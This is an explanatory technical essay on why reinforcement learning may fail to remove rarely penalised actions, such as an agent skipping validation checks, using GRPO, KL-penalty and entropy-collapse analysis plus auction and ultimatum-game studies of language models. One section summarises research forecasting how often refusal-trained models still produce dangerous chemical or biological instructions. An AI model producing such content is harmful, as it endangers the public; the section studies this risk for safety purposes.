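For agent 1 to learn about checking, agent 2 must make an error and agent 1 must check in some attempts and skip in others. If no record is malformed, every attempt scores 1, so every advantage is zero and agent 1 learns nothing. If agent 1 skips all 16 times and meets one malformed record, it still learns nothing about checking, because the advantages of the skips add up to zero and there is no check to compare them with.

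A larger loss doesn't always speed up learning, because GRPO, a widely used method, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, this gives the failed attempt an advantage of about −3.9 whether the malformed record lowers the score by 1 or by 100. If nothing else affects the scores in a group, the amount of damage an error does hardly changes the pressure on agent 1, which depends mainly on how often errors occur.

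### How long removal takes

If agent 2's tremble rate stays at ε, agent 1's log odds of skipping fall by εL per unit of time under the replicator equation, so moving the odds from 1:1 to 1:99 takes ln 99/(εL), or about 4.6/(εL), units of time. An update with step size η advances time by η, so smaller steps require proportionally more updates.

Ordinary policy-gradient training is slower, because it changes rare actions less. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the change in an action's logit as η times the action's probability times its advantage. If agent 1 skips with probability x, the advantage of skipping is −εL(1 − x), so the logit for skipping falls by ηεLx(1 − x) and the logit for checking rises by the same amount. The log odds fall by

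2ηεLx(1 − x)

per update. This is half the replicator's rate when agent 1 skips half the time and about a fiftieth of it when agent 1 skips 1% of the time. Adding up the time for the whole change gives about 54/(εL).

| Tremble rate (L = 1) | Time under the replicator equation | Time under ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 5,400 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 54,000 |
| 0.00001 | 460,000 | 5.4 million |

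These figures treat agent 2 as a fixed part of agent 1's environment. Garrido-Merchán warns that this is correct for a frozen opponent but not when the agents learn at the same time. In the earlier replicator example, agent 2 learned so quickly that agent 1's skipping hardly declined.

Ordinary policy gradient gives a different result, because it is slow to remove agent 2's rare errors too. Skipping eventually disappears, but slowly. If agent 1 again starts by skipping half the time and agent 2 starts with 1% of its records malformed, agent 1's skipping rate falls to 20% after about 1,300 units of time, 10% after about 6,300 and 1% after about 665,000.

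Neither calculation describes a language model exactly. The model's logits all depend on the same weights, so an update after one record also affects how the model handles others. The optimiser, the program that applies the updates, usually also rescales them.

### A dominated action that is always worse

Training can remove a strictly dominated action quickly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, describes an experiment in which the language model Kimi K2.6 was told that it was playing against a copy of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Defecting therefore earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other copy does.

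For each update, the experimenters sampled 16 answers to each of 32 prompts and scored every answer against the other 15 in its group. Excluding an answer from its own comparison slightly widens the gap between defectors and cooperators, so defectors scored 17/15 (about 1.13) points higher in every group that contained both. Each update made defection more likely, and training converged after 70 updates.

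In the validation game, the corresponding gap is the share of records that are malformed. If the number of updates needed is inversely proportional to the gap, a tremble rate of 0.01 would require about 8,000 updates and a rate of 0.001 about 80,000. The comparison is rough because optimisers rescale updates and the experimenters trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

The training also changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory of choice. This theory judges an action only by what it causes. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

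A model might therefore learn to avoid weakly dominated actions without ever losing reward by taking them. If training on strictly dominated actions teaches it to compare its options case by case, it could decide to check records even though it has never seen a malformed one. The experimenters didn't test this. They also caution that they designed the environment to make the effect easy to observe, and that the pressure in more general multi-agent training may be much weaker and noisier.

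### What a KL penalty allows

With a KL penalty, agent 1's training maximises

1 − xεL − β[x ln(x/x₀) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − x₀))],

where x₀ is how often the starting model skips and β is the strength of the penalty. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

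x/(1 − x) = x₀/(1 − x₀) · exp(−εL/β).

Training thus multiplies the starting odds by exp(−εL/β), however long it continues. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and β = 0.05, the multiplier is 0.98. The table shows how often agent 1 skips at the optimum if L is 1 and it skips 50% of the time before training.

| Tremble rate | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.5% | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | 45.0% | 26.9% | 0.005% |
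| 0.1 | 11.9% | 0.005% | Practically 0 |

At β = 0.05, cutting the odds a hundredfold requires an expected loss of 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23. If L is 1, nearly a quarter of records have to be malformed to reach that loss. If one in 1,000 is malformed, L has to be about 230.

The same penalty does little to preserve agent 2's errors. While agent 1 skips half the time, sending a malformed record lowers agent 2's payoff by 0.5 on average. This multiplies the odds that agent 2 sends one by exp(−10), so an error rate of 1% falls to about one in two million. Agent 1's expected loss from skipping becomes so small that its odds of skipping hardly change.

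A KL penalty can be useful for other reasons. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports an argument that it stabilises learning and reduces overfitting to misleading rewards. Developers can leave the penalty out, and then the length of training and the number of errors during training limit how much agent 1 improves.

### How many errors a training run contains

At a tremble rate of 0.00001, a batch of 1,024 samples contains at least one malformed record with probability 1 − 0.99999¹⁰²⁴, or about 1%. If agent 1 skips half the time, only about one batch in 200 contains a malformed record that lowers its reward.

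A whole training run may still contain a few malformed records. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained models for about 2,400 updates, judging by the proportions in a 2025 summary of the paper. At 1,024 samples per update, a run of that length would have about 2.5 million samples and contain about 25 malformed records, 12 of them unchecked. The Kimi run was much shorter, and a run of its size (35,840 samples) would have only a 30% chance of containing any malformed record.

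Even when errors are more frequent, other variation in score can hide their effect. Suppose half of agent 1's attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the check, and that it skips the check half the time. In a batch of 1,024, the difference in average score between skips and checks then has a standard error of about 0.031. If the tremble rate is 0.001 and L is 1, trembles cause an expected difference of only 0.001, about 31 times smaller than the standard error. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 4 million samples, or 3,900 batches.

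On average, the other failures don't favour skipping more than checking, but there are so many of them that chance can move agent 1's behaviour in either direction before the expected loss has much effect.

### Noise that shrinks during training

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the randomness on which the argument depends. Cui and colleagues measured the entropy of models' token choices during training on reasoning tasks. Entropy dropped sharply early in training and kept falling in runs that did nothing to counter it, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse. According to the summary, the experiments covered 11 models from four families and three training algorithms, all with the KL penalty set to zero. After the first 200 updates, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual improvement.

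A fall in average entropy doesn't determine how much any particular error rate has changed. When a model chooses between a right token and a wrong one, an error rate of 1% gives an entropy of 0.056. Reducing that entropy by 73% would lower the error rate to about 0.2%. But most of the entropy comes from positions where the model is uncertain, so error rates at other positions could fall by more or less than this.

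Training lowers entropy if the model already favours the outputs that score well, because it then concentrates probability on them. Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit, and report that the covariance is positive for most of training. *ENVS* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to use graphical interfaces, adds that the fall in entropy compounds, because each update uses samples from a distribution that earlier updates have already narrowed.

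Training can also raise entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that training flattens the distribution if improbable answers receive the reward and probable ones don't. It also reports results that the standard formula doesn't predict and attributes them to an interaction between entropy and clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability.

In the validation game, entropy collapse may lead Agent 2 to send fewer malformed records, which weakens Agent 1's reason to check. It may also lead Agent 1 to settle on one action early, perhaps because of unrelated rewards. If Agent 1 settles on skipping, it no longer learns anything about checking.

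Developers have several ways to keep models exploring. Sampling at a higher temperature during training delays the collapse in entropy but doesn't prevent it, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*. Another method, clip-higher, raises the upper limit on updates so that improbable tokens can gain more probability when they lead to good results. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) finds that this partly counteracts the collapse.

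Cui and colleagues propose two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. In one setup described in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), KL-Cov penalises only 0.02% of tokens. Its penalty compares the model with the version that produced the latest samples, not the starting model, so it slows change without setting a final limit like the one in the table above. Documentation for the training library verl reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

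*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that Clip-Cov slows entropy collapse but doesn't solve every case. It also describes runs in which low entropy was a sign of useful learning. Developers use these remedies to find better answers, and a method that preserves several promising lines of reasoning won't necessarily preserve malformed records.

### Rare behaviour that training leaves behind

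Training against a behaviour doesn't usually reduce its probability to zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, which developers train models to refuse. It estimates each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply contains the unwanted behaviour. Many requests that models nearly always refused still had a small chance of producing useful instructions.

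Small probabilities add up over many requests. If request i produces the behaviour with probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of 10,000 independent requests has a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting a behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that the combined risk can be high even when no single request is likely to elicit the behaviour.

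They also forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of requests than they had tested. They gave each tested request a score of −ln(−ln p), which rises with its elicitation probability p. They then fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, and extended it to the larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the tests on misuse.

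The method could help an analyst estimate a tremble rate when a few unusual records cause most of the errors. Suppose agent 2 handles 1,000 kinds of record equally often. It errs on one kind 1% of the time and on each of the others once in a million times. Its average error rate is about 1.1 in 100,000, and the first kind accounts for 91% of the errors. A training set with 100 randomly chosen kinds has a 90% chance of leaving that kind out.

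Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and kept the type of request the same, so their estimates could be wrong for documents from a new source. Their results show that penalised behaviour can persist at low rates, but they don't show that every possible action does.

### Training and deployment at different temperatures

The tremble rate also differs between training and deployment if the temperature changes. Suppose one token determines whether agent 1 checks and another determines whether agent 2's record is good, and both agents train at T = 0.5. At the end of training, agent 1 skips the check in 1% of jobs and agent 2 sends a malformed record in one job in 10,000. If these errors are independent, both occur in one job in a million.

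If an operator deploys both agents at T = 1, the odds of each mistake become the square root of what they were in training. Agent 1 skips the check 9.1% of the time, and agent 2 errs about 1% of the time. An unchecked malformed record occurs in about 9 of every 10,000 jobs, 900 times as often as in training. Because checking hardly mattered in training, agent 1 may not have learned to do it reliably enough for the noisier setting.

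Training at T = 1 and deploying at a lower temperature is usually safer, because the lower temperature makes both agents' mistakes rarer if each agent already favours its good action. If agent 1 has learned to check, it will keep checking even if greedy decoding removes all of agent 2's errors. But if training was too short and agent 1 still skips the check 60% of the time, greedy decoding makes it skip every time. Any error that remains in agent 2's output, such as a date format it always misreads, then goes unchecked.

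### Bids in second-price auctions

Auctions are one way to test whether language models still choose weakly dominated actions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you weakly dominates every other bid. Suppose it is worth $30 to you. If you bid $25 and the best rival bid is $27, you miss a $3 profit. If you bid $35 and the best rival bid is $32, you win but lose $2. Neither bid ever leaves you better off than bidding $30.

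Here the rivals' private values provide the variation that trembles provide in the validation game. Suppose two rivals bid their true values, drawn evenly from $0 to $50. A bidder with a value of $30 makes an average profit of $3.60 by bidding $30. Bidding $25 lowers this profit by about 27 cents, and bidding $29 lowers it by about 1 cent. Even where the relevant cases are common, training would do very little to discourage small deviations.

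Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran such auctions with three bidders and told each to maximise expected profit. The table shows the average distance between bid and true value as a percentage of the average value. The human figure is their reconstruction from published experiments.

| Bidder | Average deviation |
|---|---|
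| People | 5.65% |
| GPT-4o | 8.69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.01% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.89% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.20% |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before bidding, made almost no errors. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) reports that a panel of more capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bid close to their true values. Weakly dominated bids are therefore common in older and smaller models but rare in the strongest ones tested.

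In a smaller experiment with two models from the same developer, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that Llama 4 Scout won with a truthful bid in 30 of 30 auctions and Llama 3.1 8B in only 1 of 30. Llama 4 Scout had seemed less truthful in an earlier run because the program took the first number in each reply as the bid, even when that number came from the reasoning. The item went to the right bidder in all 60 auctions, so the winners' misstated bids did not reduce their profits, and a reward based on profit would not have discouraged such bids.

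Random token choices explain few of the errors in these auctions. Zhu and colleagues asked four older models to write a short plan before each bid. When a plan named a dollar amount, the bid matched it almost exactly, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. The mistakes were already in the plans, most often because the model reasoned as if the winner paid its own bid, which would make bidding below its value the way to profit.

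Sampling could still have determined which plan a model wrote, but at the temperature of 0.5 that Zhu and colleagues used, about 40% of the plans in the sealed-bid auctions were identical to another plan that the same model wrote under the same conditions and with the same value. All four models also bid below value on average, by $0.50 to $5.30, whereas purely random slips could be above or below value.

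The models bid better, without further training, when the prompt explained the auction more fully. When Zhu and colleagues explained in the prompt that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, the average deviation fell from $3.20 to $1.95, although the models' plans almost never repeated the explanation. Setting out what happens when a bidder wins and when it loses reduced the deviation to $1.29.

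Direct imitation of people also does not fully explain the models' bids. About 92% of the untruthful bids in the human experiments were above the bidder's value, while 81% of GPT-4o's clear deviations and all of Gemini's were below it. Of the five models, only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly overbid, as people do. The others may have applied common advice about keeping a profit margin, which probably appears often in their training text.

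### Low offers in ultimatum games

Evidence from ultimatum games is older and harder to interpret. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 rejected low but positive offers. A policy of rejecting such offers is weakly dominated only if money is all the responder values, so it may not be a mistake for a responder that also values fairness.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether models respond to emotion as people do. Most models rejected more ultimatum game offers when the experimenters induced sadness or disgust than in a neutral condition, the same direction of effect as in human studies. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of those studies, because the game is so well known.

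Imitation is a more plausible explanation here than in the auctions, because the models' responses resemble people's. Sampling noise would not by itself make rejection more common after a sad prompt. Neither study shows whether the newest models still reject low offers, or whether training with occasional low offers would change their behaviour.

### Too weak to train away and still costly

A loss can have almost no effect on training and still matter in deployment. Suppose agents complete a billion jobs, skip the check half the time and receive a malformed record once in a million jobs. If skips and errors are independent, the agents will put about 500 malformed records into databases unchecked (10⁹ × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶).

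With L = 1 and β = 0.05, the same tremble rate multiplies the odds of skipping by 0.99998. Under the replicator equation without a KL penalty, skipping would take 4.6 million units of time to fall to 1%. A run of 2.5 million samples would contain only one or two unchecked malformed records.

Whether an operator can ignore 500 bad records depends on what they cost. At $50 each, the total is $25,000. If a check costs a hundredth of a cent, checking the half billion unchecked jobs would cost $50,000, so it would be cheaper to accept the losses. At $10,000 each, the bad records would cost $5 million, and the checks would be well worth buying. The tremble rate is the same in both cases, so the chance that an error occurs at all during training is the same too.

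Developers can strengthen the pressure to check by adding malformed records to the training data. If 23% of the records are malformed and L is 1, training with β = 0.05 can reduce skipping from 50% to 1%. But agent 1 may learn to check only when a job resembles the training data, so developers would also need to test it on jobs where errors are rare. They could instead deduct 0.23 points for every unchecked write. Skipping would then be strictly worse than checking, and agent 1 could learn to check even if agent 2 never made a mistake.
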